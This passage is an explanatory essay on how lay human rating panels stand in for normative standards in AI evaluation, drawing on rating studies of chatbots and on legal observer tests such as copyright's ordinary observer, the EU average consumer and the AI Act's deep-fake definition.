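# Lay Human Raters as Stand-ins for Normative Standards in AI Evaluation

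## What lay panels do in AI evaluation

Lay raters are people without special training in a subject whom researchers and companies recruit to judge what AI systems produce. A panel is the group of raters whose judgments go into one result. Developers use panels for questions that no program can settle by calculation, such as whether a chatbot's reply is offensive or whether a generated picture passes for a photograph. The panel usually stands in for the public or the product's users, and sometimes for an ordinary person described in a rule.

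*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a study from Facebook's AI research group, illustrates the whole procedure. The researchers measured how often people could goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. They took 180 conversations in which paid online workers had tried to do this, let each model under test write the next reply, and had three raters judge every reply. When a user said that old people were gross, for example, the base model agreed. Raters found 55% of the base model's replies OK. The researchers then added a filter, a second program that spots unsafe replies and changes the subject, and the share rose to 94.4%.

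That share is the model's safety score. Raters who disliked a reply also had to guess how much of the population would find it unsafe (under 10%, under half, or more than half), so they were estimating public opinion as well as supplying a sample of it. For the base model, 12.2% of replies landed in the worst group.

### From recruitment to the reported figure

Researchers need to define what they are measuring before they recruit raters. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of measuring how much a chatbot demeans social groups. Researchers have to pick the groups, decide what "demeaning" means, and list things a reader can spot in a text, such as a comparison of a group to an animal. They then write guidelines, with examples and counterexamples, and decide whom to ask. Sociolinguists know the patterns of demeaning language, members of the groups know how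 it feels to be its target, and online workers are cheap to hire but may need more training. A study that only asks "is this offensive?" leaves most of these decisions to each rater.

Researchers mostly recruit raters on platforms such as Prolific, where people sign up to do paid studies, and set conditions for who can take part. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful generated images, required raters to have opted in to harmful content, have at least a technical or community college education, hold an approval rating of 95 or more from earlier tasks, speak fluent English and live in the United States or the United Kingdom. Each condition is reasonable, but the opt-in requirement excludes people who would rather not look at harmful images, and they may well be the ones who react most strongly.

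Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) documented their instructions and rating process in detail in *PluriHarms*. They paid $15 an hour, gave 202 people a short reading test, took 108 of them into the main study and ended with ratings from 100. The raters judged requests that a user might send to a chatbot, not the chatbot's replies, on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top. Between those points, raters were instructed to follow their own values. Each person rated 150 requests, and the median session lasted 65 minutes.

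Some people click through rating tasks without reading, so researchers plant items with an obvious right answer and exclude raters who miss them. The share of raters removed varies widely. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) started with 400 raters, dropped 158 for failing the planted items and a few dozen more for rushing or not finishing, and kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed 19 of 123 raters, including some who had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

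A quality check can also determine part of the result in advance. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), raters judged whether chatbot replies were appropriate, which the researchers defined as "acceptable behaviour in a work environment". To exclude spammers, the researchers removed anyone who gave high ratings to sexual replies more than 55% of the time. That rule also removes raters who sincerely find such replies acceptable.

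Planted items no longer establish that a human is answering, either. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a fairly simple AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Still, raters' actual use of chatbots looks rare for now. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions showed help from it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. The true rate may be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have. Roughly half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the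 formats that rating panels use. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended text, so there is little to prevent AI use in these formats from growing.

Finally, the researchers combine the remaining ratings by majority vote, averaging or a more elaborate method, and publish a number. Most studies collect three to five ratings per item, but Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected an unusually high 104 per conversation.

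### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Raters can judge one output at a time, with a yes-or-no answer or a score on a scale, or they can compare two outputs and pick one. Xu and colleagues had raters judge single replies for safety and compare pairs of conversations for quality by answering "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Raters chose the filtered model over the unfiltered one in 47% of comparisons, a difference too small to be statistically significant, so the filter did not make the chatbot noticeably duller.

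Comparison scales up well. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, had 23,404 people chat with two anonymous models at once and then name a winner or a tie on five qualities. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each of 28 models, equal to the number of points it could expect from playing every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Raters declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing the overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. The high tie rate could mean that the models were equally safe or that an ordinary chat gives raters nothing to judge safety by.

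What a comparison leaves out is whether either answer was any good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, put this in a simple form. Let *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ be the quality a voter perceives in answers A and B, and let *r* be the least quality the voter will accept. Then:

- the voter rejects both answers if max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*;
- otherwise the voter prefers A if *q*ₐ > *q*ᵦ, and B if the reverse holds.

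The acceptance level *r* determines whether a voter rejects both models and so drops out of the choice between them. Chen and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two unnamed models and may also vote that both are bad. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from the start. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters may have raised their demands or become better at noticing flaws, and the votes are not enough to tell which. Either way, the rankings held, but a judgment of "acceptable" from 2023 means something different from one made a year later.

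### What developers do with the ratings

Lay panels produce scores used to compare models or decide whether one is fit for release. Their ratings also shape the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model toward the kind that people preferred, so the model picks up the panel's tastes. For this reason, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* recruited its raters from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, with 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workforce that rates training data. When standards drift over time, a developer who pools labels from different years trains the model on different standards.

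Human ratings also serve to check automated judges, which are language models that score outputs in place of people. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to score how 24 models behaved across 904 difficult scenarios. To check its scores, they had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores correlated strongly with the average human scores, at 0.84. The judge and the raters agreed much less on which kinds of bad behaviour had occurred, with an overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters were "specialised AI participants", so the check is weaker evidence of how ordinary people would have scored the same conversations.

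### Three kinds of standard

What a panel's vote is worth depends on what kind of standard it is supposed to apply.

With an *observer-defined standard*, ordinary people's reactions determine whether an output meets the standard, such as whether a generated picture looks real to the public. An *independent standard* has an answer that does not depend on what raters think, such as whether a chatbot's diagnosis is correct. An *idealised observer* is a person described by a rule, who may be more careful or better informed than real people. Such figures are common in law. If a company forbids its office chatbot to write anything that a reasonable colleague would find degrading, the reasonable colleague is an idealised observer.

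Suppose 100 raters answer yes or no, and 60 say yes.

If the question was whether the picture looks real to people, the 60% result measures the answer directly, and the only remaining doubt is about sampling. With 100 raters drawn at random from the target population (the people whose judgment the standard refers to), the usual 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The public as a whole can't be wrong about whether the picture looks real to people, because its judgment is the fact being measured. That judgment can change, though, as it did when Chatbot Arena voters came to rate models less favorably even though the models had stayed the same.

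If the question was whether the diagnosis is correct, a 60% vote is fallible evidence, and its strength depends on how often raters approve correct and wrong diagnoses. If they approve 60% of correct diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones, a single yes triples the odds that the diagnosis is right. If they approve 60% of wrong ones as well, a yes doesn't change the odds. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) suggests how this can happen. Participants read chatbot advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, and rated how confident they felt about following it and how difficult that would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had labelled perfect and answers that experts had faulted. Only 22 answers were labelled perfect, so the study could have missed a real difference.

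If the question was about a reasonable colleague, the 60% figure describes real people, and somebody still has to compare them with that ideal. Many of the 60% may have skimmed the message and misread it, and the other 40% may not have known that one word in it was a slur. The reasonable colleague imagined by the rule reads carefully and knows the word. The vote is relevant because a standard that almost nobody shares would be an odd measure of reasonableness, but the vote alone can't settle what a reasonable colleague would think.

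Rating forms often mix these standards without indicating which one applies to each question. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked raters whether a conversation incites hatred, which depends at least partly on how people take it, and whether it contains theories that are "demonstrably false". The same raters answered both questions with yes, no or unsure.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) states that random error harms reliability and systematic error harms validity.

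*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height to explain the difference between random and shared error. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error, *ĥ*ₙ = *h* + *ε*ₙ. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, the average of many readings approaches *h*. But when people report their heights on dating websites, men and women both add a little, and men add more. Averaging ten thousand profiles therefore gives a very stable figure that is too high. Similarly, adding raters to a panel reduces random error but does not correct a mistake the raters share.

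Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If three raters check ten chatbot answers for accuracy, and two of the answers repeat a popular myth that all three raters believe, they will mark all ten as accurate. Adding a thousand more raters who believe the myth would not correct the result. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in education research, where a team that defines student engagement as raising hands can agree on every label and miss every quiet student who is paying attention.

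Raw agreement can overstate even reliability, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two raters who ignore the text and each label 90% of replies OK at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). *Counting on Consensus* (2026) therefore recommends statistics that correct for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which would be zero for these two raters. It is calculated as (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

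Lay panels are less consistent than their published labels suggest. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues gathered 40 ratings on each of 990 chatbot conversations and repeated the exercise four months later. Of the 19 raters who took part both times, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, which is not many at 25 questions per conversation, but one did so 3,199 times. On about a quarter of the conversations, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal. For an observer-defined standard, such a split may be valid, because the public may be divided. But a panel of three will hide it. When opinion is evenly split, three random raters agree unanimously one time in four, and their majority is equally likely to be "safe" or "unsafe".

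### Where a panel can fail

A lay panel can be a poor stand-in for a normative standard for several reasons. The standard may describe a person more careful or better informed than any rater, as legal tests often do, or it may concern morality or political neutrality, where people dispute whether public opinion settles anything. Raters' answers can change with the wording of the question and with what they know about an output's source. The panel may differ from the target population, and lay people may judge differently from experts. A majority vote and an average of the same ratings can give different verdicts. Raters may also be unable to tell similar outputs apart or to check a difficult answer. A language model used in place of the panel can reproduce any of these faults from the human judgments it imitates, and it adds any errors it makes in imitating them.

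## The observer that legal tests describe

Courts relied on imagined observers long before people began rating chatbots. Legal rules define who the observer is and what that person knows, and a judge or jury then decides as that observer would. Some rules also forbid experts to help. Several of these tests now apply to AI outputs, including chatbot summaries of novels and fake images of real people.

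### Copyright's ordinary observer

US copyright law protects an author's expression of an idea but leaves the idea itself free for others to use. Some copying is therefore lawful, but a copy infringes if it is *substantially similar* to the original, meaning that it takes too much of the protected expression. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has said how much is too much, so the lower courts have developed their own tests.

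The traditional observer comes from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the composer Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of stealing from his songs. Lim and Volokh (2026) explain the test in *Brief of Amici Curiae Profs. Daryl Lim and Eugene Volokh*, a filing by two law professors who are not parties to the case they address. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, first asked whether Porter had copied, and allowed experts to analyze the songs and testify on that question. If he had, the court then asked whether he took too much. For this second question it wanted "the response of the ordinary lay hearer" and held expert analysis irrelevant. Composers write popular music for lay listeners, so the court asked how much Porter had taken of what pleased those listeners' ears. It left the decision to a jury, and added in a footnote that a judge could properly exclude tone-deaf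 people from the jury.

This comes close to an observer-defined standard, because the audience's reaction is what counts. But listeners can find two songs alike for reasons that copyright ignores, such as a chord pattern that anyone may use. Lim and Volokh give the example of two pictures of dolphins crossing underwater, which will look alike whoever made them. For such works the Second Circuit uses a "more discerning" observer, who looks for similarity only in the elements that copyright protects. The same observer is also supposed to compare the "total concept and feel" of the works without dissecting them, and it's hard to see how a lay person could do both at once.

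Courts' use of experts also differs from what they write about it. *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (Asay, 2022) examined a random sample of 1,005 opinions issued between 1978 and 2020. Courts used expert evidence more often on whether the defendant took too much, where *Arnstein* excludes it, than on whether the defendant copied at all, where *Arnstein* allows it. When courts discussed the limits on what copyright protects, defendants won overwhelmingly. That may partly reflect the kind of case in which those limits arise, but it also suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone tells the observer what to disregard.

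### The Ninth Circuit's two tests

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, took a different route in *Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977). The makers of the children's television show *H.R. Pufnstuf* had sued over McDonald's advertisements with a similar cast of characters, among them Mayor McCheese. In its present form, the resulting procedure has two steps once the plaintiff has proved copying:

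1. In the *extrinsic test*, the court lists the objective features of both works, removes those that copyright doesn't protect, and compares the rest. Experts may testify. A judge may decide this step without a jury if the answer is clear enough.
2. In the *intrinsic test*, the jury compares the works as a whole, from the standpoint of an ordinary reasonable observer. Experts may not help.

A plaintiff has to win on both parts of the test. The Fourth and Eighth Circuits use versions of the same procedure, while the Second, Third, Fifth, Seventh and D.C. Circuits follow *Arnstein*. Courts could therefore judge the same two works from the viewpoint of a different imagined observer, depending on where the plaintiff sues.

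In 1977 the extrinsic test covered only similarity of ideas, and the intrinsic test covered expression. Over the next decade judges moved more and more features of expression, such as mood and theme, into the extrinsic test. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the Ninth Circuit kept the intrinsic test while acknowledging that it had become a subjective judgment "virtually devoid of analysis".

### A photograph and a tattoo

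The consequences became clear in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis holding a finger to his lips. Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers, styled his hair, chose his clothes and set the lighting. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, used the portrait for a free tattoo on a friend's arm. She traced the photograph, made a stencil from the tracing and applied it to his skin, then shaded the tattoo freehand with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the result on social media as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

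Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. The jurors inspected the tattoo on the friend's arm. Von Drachenberg testified that she had changed the shading and highlights, added movement to the hair and left out the black background. The jury found that the tattoo, the sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Von Drachenberg conceded that four more posts, which showed the photograph itself, were similar, but the jury found that they were fair use, a defence that permits some copying.

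On January 2, 2026, three appeals judges upheld the verdict because Sedlik needed to win both tests, the jury had found against him on the intrinsic one, and the court does not second-guess a jury's subjective impression. They therefore did not rule on the extrinsic test.

Two of the three judges then wrote that the law they had just applied was wrong. Judge Kim Wardlaw pointed out that the Copyright Act excludes "concepts" from protection, while the jury had to compare the works' "total *concept* and feel". A work's feel may also come from parts that nobody owns. Her deeper objection was that copyright protects artists from theft, and theft can occur without an ordinary observer noticing. People untrained in photography or tattooing may overlook similarities that analysis would make obvious. They may also feel that a photograph and a tattoo are different kinds of thing, in which case copying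 into a new medium would almost never infringe.

Judge Anthony Johnstone added that even if juries erred equally often for and against defendants, appeals would correct only the errors that hurt defendants. When a jury finds similarity that comes only from unprotected features, the defendant can appeal under the extrinsic test, and the Ninth Circuit has reversed several such verdicts. When a jury misses the copying of protected features, the plaintiff has no remedy, and the court had never reversed a finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test. Johnstone wrote that "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings." Both judges would have found that the tattoo infringed.

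We can't tell from the jury's answer what the jurors were thinking. They may have discounted Davis's face, which Sedlik doesn't own, and found that too little of Sedlik's own contribution remained. The trial judge assumed something like this. Or the jurors may have disregarded the tracing because the tattoo felt warmer or livelier than the photograph. Similarly, when a rater answers only "not offensive", we can't tell which definition of offensive the rater had in mind.

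### The case for lay jurors

*Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors in Support of Appellees* (Tushnet, 2024) had defended the verdict before the appeal was heard. The professors mainly argue that proving copying does not prove infringement, and that the tracing shows only that Von Drachenberg copied. They compare the case to a dispute over the television series *The Greatest American Hero*, whose hero was recognisably based on Superman. The Second Circuit found no infringement there because the new material had changed the overall impression. The professors argue that if every recognisable borrowing infringed, the owners of Superman could stop anyone from creating a strong man who flies and wears a cape.

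The professors also think the jury was well placed to judge. Much of what makes the photograph recognisable is Davis himself. Whether the changes to light, texture and composition altered the effect of what Sedlik had added depends on how people see the two pictures. The jurors had seen the actual tattoo, and the professors cite research in which people evaluated paintings differently in person than on a screen. But the jurors also knew much that an ordinary viewer wouldn't, including the tattoo artist's account of her choices, and experiments suggest that such background can shift judgments of similarity.

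Hollywood studios also want to keep the ordinary observer, although they both bring and defend infringement suits. In its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in support of neither side, the Motion Picture Association argues that people experience a film or a song as a whole, so a purely analytic comparison can miss what was taken. In *Krofft*, each costume and character differed in detail, yet the jury found the combination substantially similar. The association would replace "total concept and feel" with "artistic effect" or "artistic impression" to remove the conflict with the Copyright Act. It accepts that the tattoo jury may have been wrong, but argues that one odd verdict is a poor reason to abandon a test used for nearly 50 years.

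Changing the phrase would answer Wardlaw's point about concepts but not Johnstone's, because an "artistic impression" is as hard to review on appeal as a feeling. *Major Change in Copyright Law?* (2026), from the podcast Law, disrupted, describes a proposal in which the judge would first rule on which elements of a work copyright protects, and the jury would compare only those. An appeals court could then check the judge's ruling, and lay people would still make the comparison. This seems better than changing the phrase, though it assumes that jurors can disregard unprotected elements, such as the face in a portrait.

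The Ninth Circuit may soon decide whether to keep the intrinsic test. In June 2026 its judges voted to rehear the case before a larger bench, and Chief Judge Murguia's order in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) vacated the January opinion, which no longer counts as precedent. Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to stop using the test at the hearing in late September, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*, and the court has not yet ruled.

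### Summaries written by ChatGPT

The same standard governs claims that an AI system's output infringes. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, considered it in authors' combined suits against OpenAI. OpenAI had asked him to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels were infringing copies. Stein compared George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* with a ChatGPT summary and concluded that a more discerning observer could find them substantially similar, because the summary reproduced the novel's plot, characters and themes. He let the claim proceed without deciding whether the summary infringed, and left fair use for later.

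Infringement is harder to show for news articles, because they consist largely of facts, which copyright doesn't protect. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, nevertheless refused to dismiss a similar claim by news publishers against the AI company Cohere. Some of Cohere's summaries followed the articles' style and structure so closely that they could have copied more than facts.

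Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, reported in May that judges still required a plausible claim that AI outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiff's work before a suit over those outputs could proceed. Whitford called this a welcome trend for AI companies, partly because infringing outputs could weaken their argument that training on protected works is fair use.

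No lay person took part in the rulings by Stein and McMahon. At this early stage, a judge asks whether a reasonable jury *could* find that an observer would consider the texts similar. Each ruling also concerns particular texts. A chatbot can write a different summary each time someone asks, so one infringing summary doesn't show how often the system produces them. To measure that, a developer would need to sample many prompts and outputs, then find raters who could apply a standard on which the courts disagree.

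### When the audience is specialised

Courts sometimes need an observer with more expertise than the general public. In *Dawson v. Hinshaw Music* (1990), the Fourth Circuit considered two choral arrangements of the same spiritual. The trial judge had applied the ordinary lay observer test. The appeals court sent the case back because choir directors choose which arrangements to buy and might notice things that lay listeners miss. If the intended audience has expertise relevant to its choice, the observer must have it too, and experts may testify about how that audience would react.

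An audience can also know less than the average adult. In *Krofft*, the Ninth Circuit considered how the advertisements would affect children, who were unlikely to notice that two costumed mayors wore different sashes. The jurors were adults, so they had to imagine a child's reaction.

Courts have disagreed about whether experts may help compare software, which most lay observers can't read. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit allowed judges to use experts when they compare programs, but the Ninth Circuit kept its ban. In *Antonick v. Electronic Arts* (2016), the programmer of an early *John Madden Football* video game claimed that the company had copied his code in later versions. A jury agreed with him, but it had never seen the source code of the games it was comparing. The trial judge threw out the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision, holding that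 expert testimony could not fill the gap. Few jurors could have understood the code even if they had seen it, so the rule that protects their own impression of a song gives them almost no basis for judging code.

European design law uses the *informed user*, who knows the products in question and pays more attention than an ordinary buyer but lacks a designer's technical knowledge. In *PepsiCo v. Grupo Promer* (2011), which concerned small collectible discs given away with snacks, the EU courts accepted that this user could be a child of about five to ten or a marketing manager. The choice of target population is thus part of the legal standard, and a researcher who recruits whoever is available makes that choice without noticing.

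### The average consumer

The main standard in European consumer and trade mark law is the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this wording in *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company sold eggs with a label advertising six kinds of grain, but those grains made up only 60% of the hens' feed. Whether the label misled people depended on what an average consumer would expect, and the court said that national judges could normally decide this for themselves.

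The average consumer in EU law is an idealised observer who is assumed to read labels. Under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, the test "is not a statistical test", and judges use their own judgment about the consumer's typical reaction rather than computing an average. If 70% of shoppers never looked at a list of ingredients, a court could still hold that the average consumer would have. However, in *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that an average consumer's decisions may suffer from cognitive biases. Where a practice is likely to affect a clearly identifiable vulnerable group in particular, the directive replaces the general average with the average member of that group.

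A British judge applied the concept to a generative model in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025). Some pictures made with Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, carried garbled versions of Getty's watermarks, which Getty said infringed its trade marks. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to ask what an average consumer would make of such a watermark. The users ranged from developers who downloaded the model and ran it themselves to people who typed prompts into DreamStudio, Stability's consumer website. A developer might recognise the mark as a leftover from the training data, while someone less technical might think that Getty had supplied or licensed the picture.

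Smith found infringement in a few watermarked images from older versions of the model, and called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She decided what the users would think by weighing evidence and argument, without a jury. British courts also don't require that most consumers be confused. In *Comic Enterprises v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2016), the Court of Appeal held that confusion among a significant proportion of the relevant public can be enough, even if many others would not be confused. A majority vote from a panel of raters would therefore be the wrong test.

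### Obvious chatbots and convincing deep fakes

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires organisations that publish deep fakes to label them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on July 20, explain how to apply both rules and prescribe a different observer for each. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but national regulators will use them.

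For chatbots and other interactive systems, the observer is an average consumer, adapted to the system's likely audience. A company first works out who is likely to use the system, including foreseeable users it didn't target. It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. Professional programmers who use a coding assistant count as better informed. The expected level goes down if the likely users include children, elderly people or people with disabilities.

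The company must show that such a person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. It is not enough that people generally know chatbots exist, because they may still fail to recognise one. The Commission accepts that the AI is obvious to trained doctors who use a diagnostic system, and to players of a single-player video game who talk to its characters. It rejects the exception for helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may mistake for a human's, and for a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

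If the general public can use a system, and the public includes vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that the system is artificial, the company can't rely on the exception, even if the average person would find it obvious. A chatbot that 95% of adults recognised at once might still need a notice because of the remaining 5%.

For deep fakes, the Commission drops the average-person standard. The AI Act defines a deep fake as an image, sound recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles something in the real world and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission reads "a person" to include the different kinds of people in the foreseeable audience. Deceiving children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI may be enough for content to qualify.

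Suppose a company tests a video on 100 people who resemble its expected audience, 80 of them under 65 and 20 older. The video fools 4 of the younger viewers and 12 of the older ones. Overall it fools 16%, so the average viewer recognises it as fake. But it fools 60% of the older viewers and may therefore be a deep fake. The company would miss this if it reported only the overall figure or recruited only young adults online.

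A company doesn't have to predict how strangers will pass its content on, and one that shows a video only in a staff newsletter need not assume that the whole public will see it. Viewers' expectations also matter. The Commission says that AI-generated backgrounds and special effects in ordinary film production are unlikely to make a film falsely appear authentic, because audiences don't expect them to be real. A fully AI-generated actor, a digital replica of a dead actor or AI de-aging is likely to have that effect. Even then, an evidently artistic or satirical work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil its enjoyment.

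The content also doesn't have to depict someone real. A lifelike picture of a person who could exist is enough, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Photorealistic content is more likely to be a deep fake, but it isn't always one. In practice, the publisher first judges whether the content is a deep fake, and a regulator may later disagree. The guidelines set no percentage of deceived viewers at which content becomes a deep fake, so testing it on real people can support that judgment but can't replace it.

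### Digital forgeries in US law

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. The act covers AI-generated images as "digital forgeries" and defines them using a single observer, a reasonable person. An intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, is a digital forgery if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction".

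An image that software can expose as fake in a second may still qualify, because the reasonable person isn't a forensic analyst. The definition also makes no allowance for children or other viewers who are easier to fool. A crude fake that would deceive only the most trusting viewers could therefore count as a deep fake in the EU but fall outside the American definition. That is an odd result for the person depicted, who may suffer from a crude fake too.

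In a criminal trial, jurors stand in for the reasonable person. More often, a website's staff judge the image first, because the act requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which leaves no time to assemble a panel. As generated pictures become harder to tell from photographs, the definition will cover more of them, and moderators will shift from judging whether an image looks real to judging whether it shows an identifiable person who didn't consent.

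### Surveys as evidence

Judges imagine observers even though courts can question real people, and surveys are routine in American trade mark cases. The classic design comes from *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976), a dispute over lamps and bulbs sold under a name close to that of Union Carbide's Eveready batteries. Interviewers showed people the defendant's lamp and asked who they thought made it, why, and what else the same company sold. Many couldn't name Union Carbide but did name its batteries, which showed that they connected the lamp with the batteries' maker.

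Lawyers on the other side attack such surveys on grounds that also apply to AI evaluation. The people questioned must come from the target population, which in a trade mark case usually means likely buyers of the product. The questions must not suggest the answer. A good survey also has a control group, which sees a similar product without the disputed feature. If 30% of people connect the disputed lamp with Union Carbide and 12% of the control group do the same with an ordinary lamp, the name accounts for about 18 percentage points. Rating studies often lack a control group. If a panel judges 30% of a chatbot's answers unfair, it may be reacting partly to the topics, and measuring that effect would require ratings of other answers to the same questions.

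English judges are more sceptical. In *Imperial Group v. Philip Morris* (1984), the High Court required parties to disclose every survey they had run, with the exact questions, the full answers and the instructions to interviewers, so that nobody could run several and show the court only the most favourable. In *Interflora v. Marks & Spencer* (2012), the Court of Appeal added that judges should admit a survey only if it is likely to have real value, enough to justify its cost. For everyday goods, judges consider themselves able to judge what the average consumer would think, since they are consumers too. In *Gut Springenheide*, the Court of Justice allowed surveys where a national judge has particular difficulty deciding whether a label misleads.

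Surveys suit trade mark law because its legal question is close to observer-defined. If enough real buyers mistake one company's goods for another's, the harm has occurred. Surveys suit copyright law less well. In the dispute over *The Greatest American Hero*, Warner Bros. offered a survey in which viewers said the new hero reminded them of Superman. The Second Circuit gave it little weight, because substantial similarity is "not a concept familiar to the public at large". Viewers can report that one character reminds them of another, but to say whether the resemblance is unlawful, they would first have to know which parts of Superman anyone is free to use.

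## When public judgement can define what is reasonable, moral or neutral

When most of a panel finds a chatbot's reply unreasonable, the developer has to decide whether the panel's opinion makes the reply unreasonable or is only evidence that it is. Legal scholars have long argued about the same question, mostly about negligence, where people must pay for harm they cause by taking less than reasonable care.

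### Whether the standard should follow opinion

*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the arguments for and against letting the public define what is reasonable. One argument in favour is that nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an action reasonable. The philosopher John Gardner held that the law uses the word "reasonable" to hand such questions to ordinary people, who can weigh all the reasons in front of them without a formula. Another is fair warning, since people can more easily keep to a standard that matches what they already think. Both arguments apply fairly well to chatbots. A developer can't foresee every conversation, and its staff have no obvious authority to decide for everyone else how blunt a reply may be.

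The usual objection is that a whole community can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the Second Circuit held the owners liable because an entire trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case refutes the idea that reasonable means common, but not the idea that it means what people approve of, since the public might well have said that tugs should carry radios.

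The UK Supreme Court also rejected that idea in 2014. British judges traditionally describe the reasonable man as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus, a London bus. The court wrote that testimony from actual passengers about what they would have done would be "beside the point", because a judge applies a legal standard.

People's judgements can also depend on things that arguably should not matter. In a 1996 experiment by Susan and Gary LaBine, mock jurors judged how a therapist had assessed a possibly dangerous patient. The therapist did the same thing in each case, but 24% of jurors found the therapist negligent when told that the patient later became violent, compared with 6% when told that no violence followed. Some psychologists defend this pattern because blaming people for bad results may teach them to take more care, but if it is an error, a larger panel would not remove it.

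### Tobia's experiments

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia, a law professor at Georgetown University, examined what ordinary people mean by "reasonable". He compared three possible meanings: average, ideal, and a mix of the two. If people mix the two, the amount they call reasonable should usually fall between the amounts they think are average and ideal.

In the first experiment, 48 online workers gave a reasonable number for each of 20 things, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with averages and ideals that other people had estimated in an earlier study. The reasonable number fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 items. In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions after reading instructions to think as jurors do, and the same was true for 18 items.

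The third experiment used 217 people and 13 questions closer to real legal disputes. Separate groups estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable and the legally reasonable amount. On 11 of the 13 questions, both kinds of reasonable amount fell in between. Some of the mean answers were:

| | Average | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
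| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Loud events a year at a field near a quiet neighbourhood | 29.9 | 13.2 | 10.5 |
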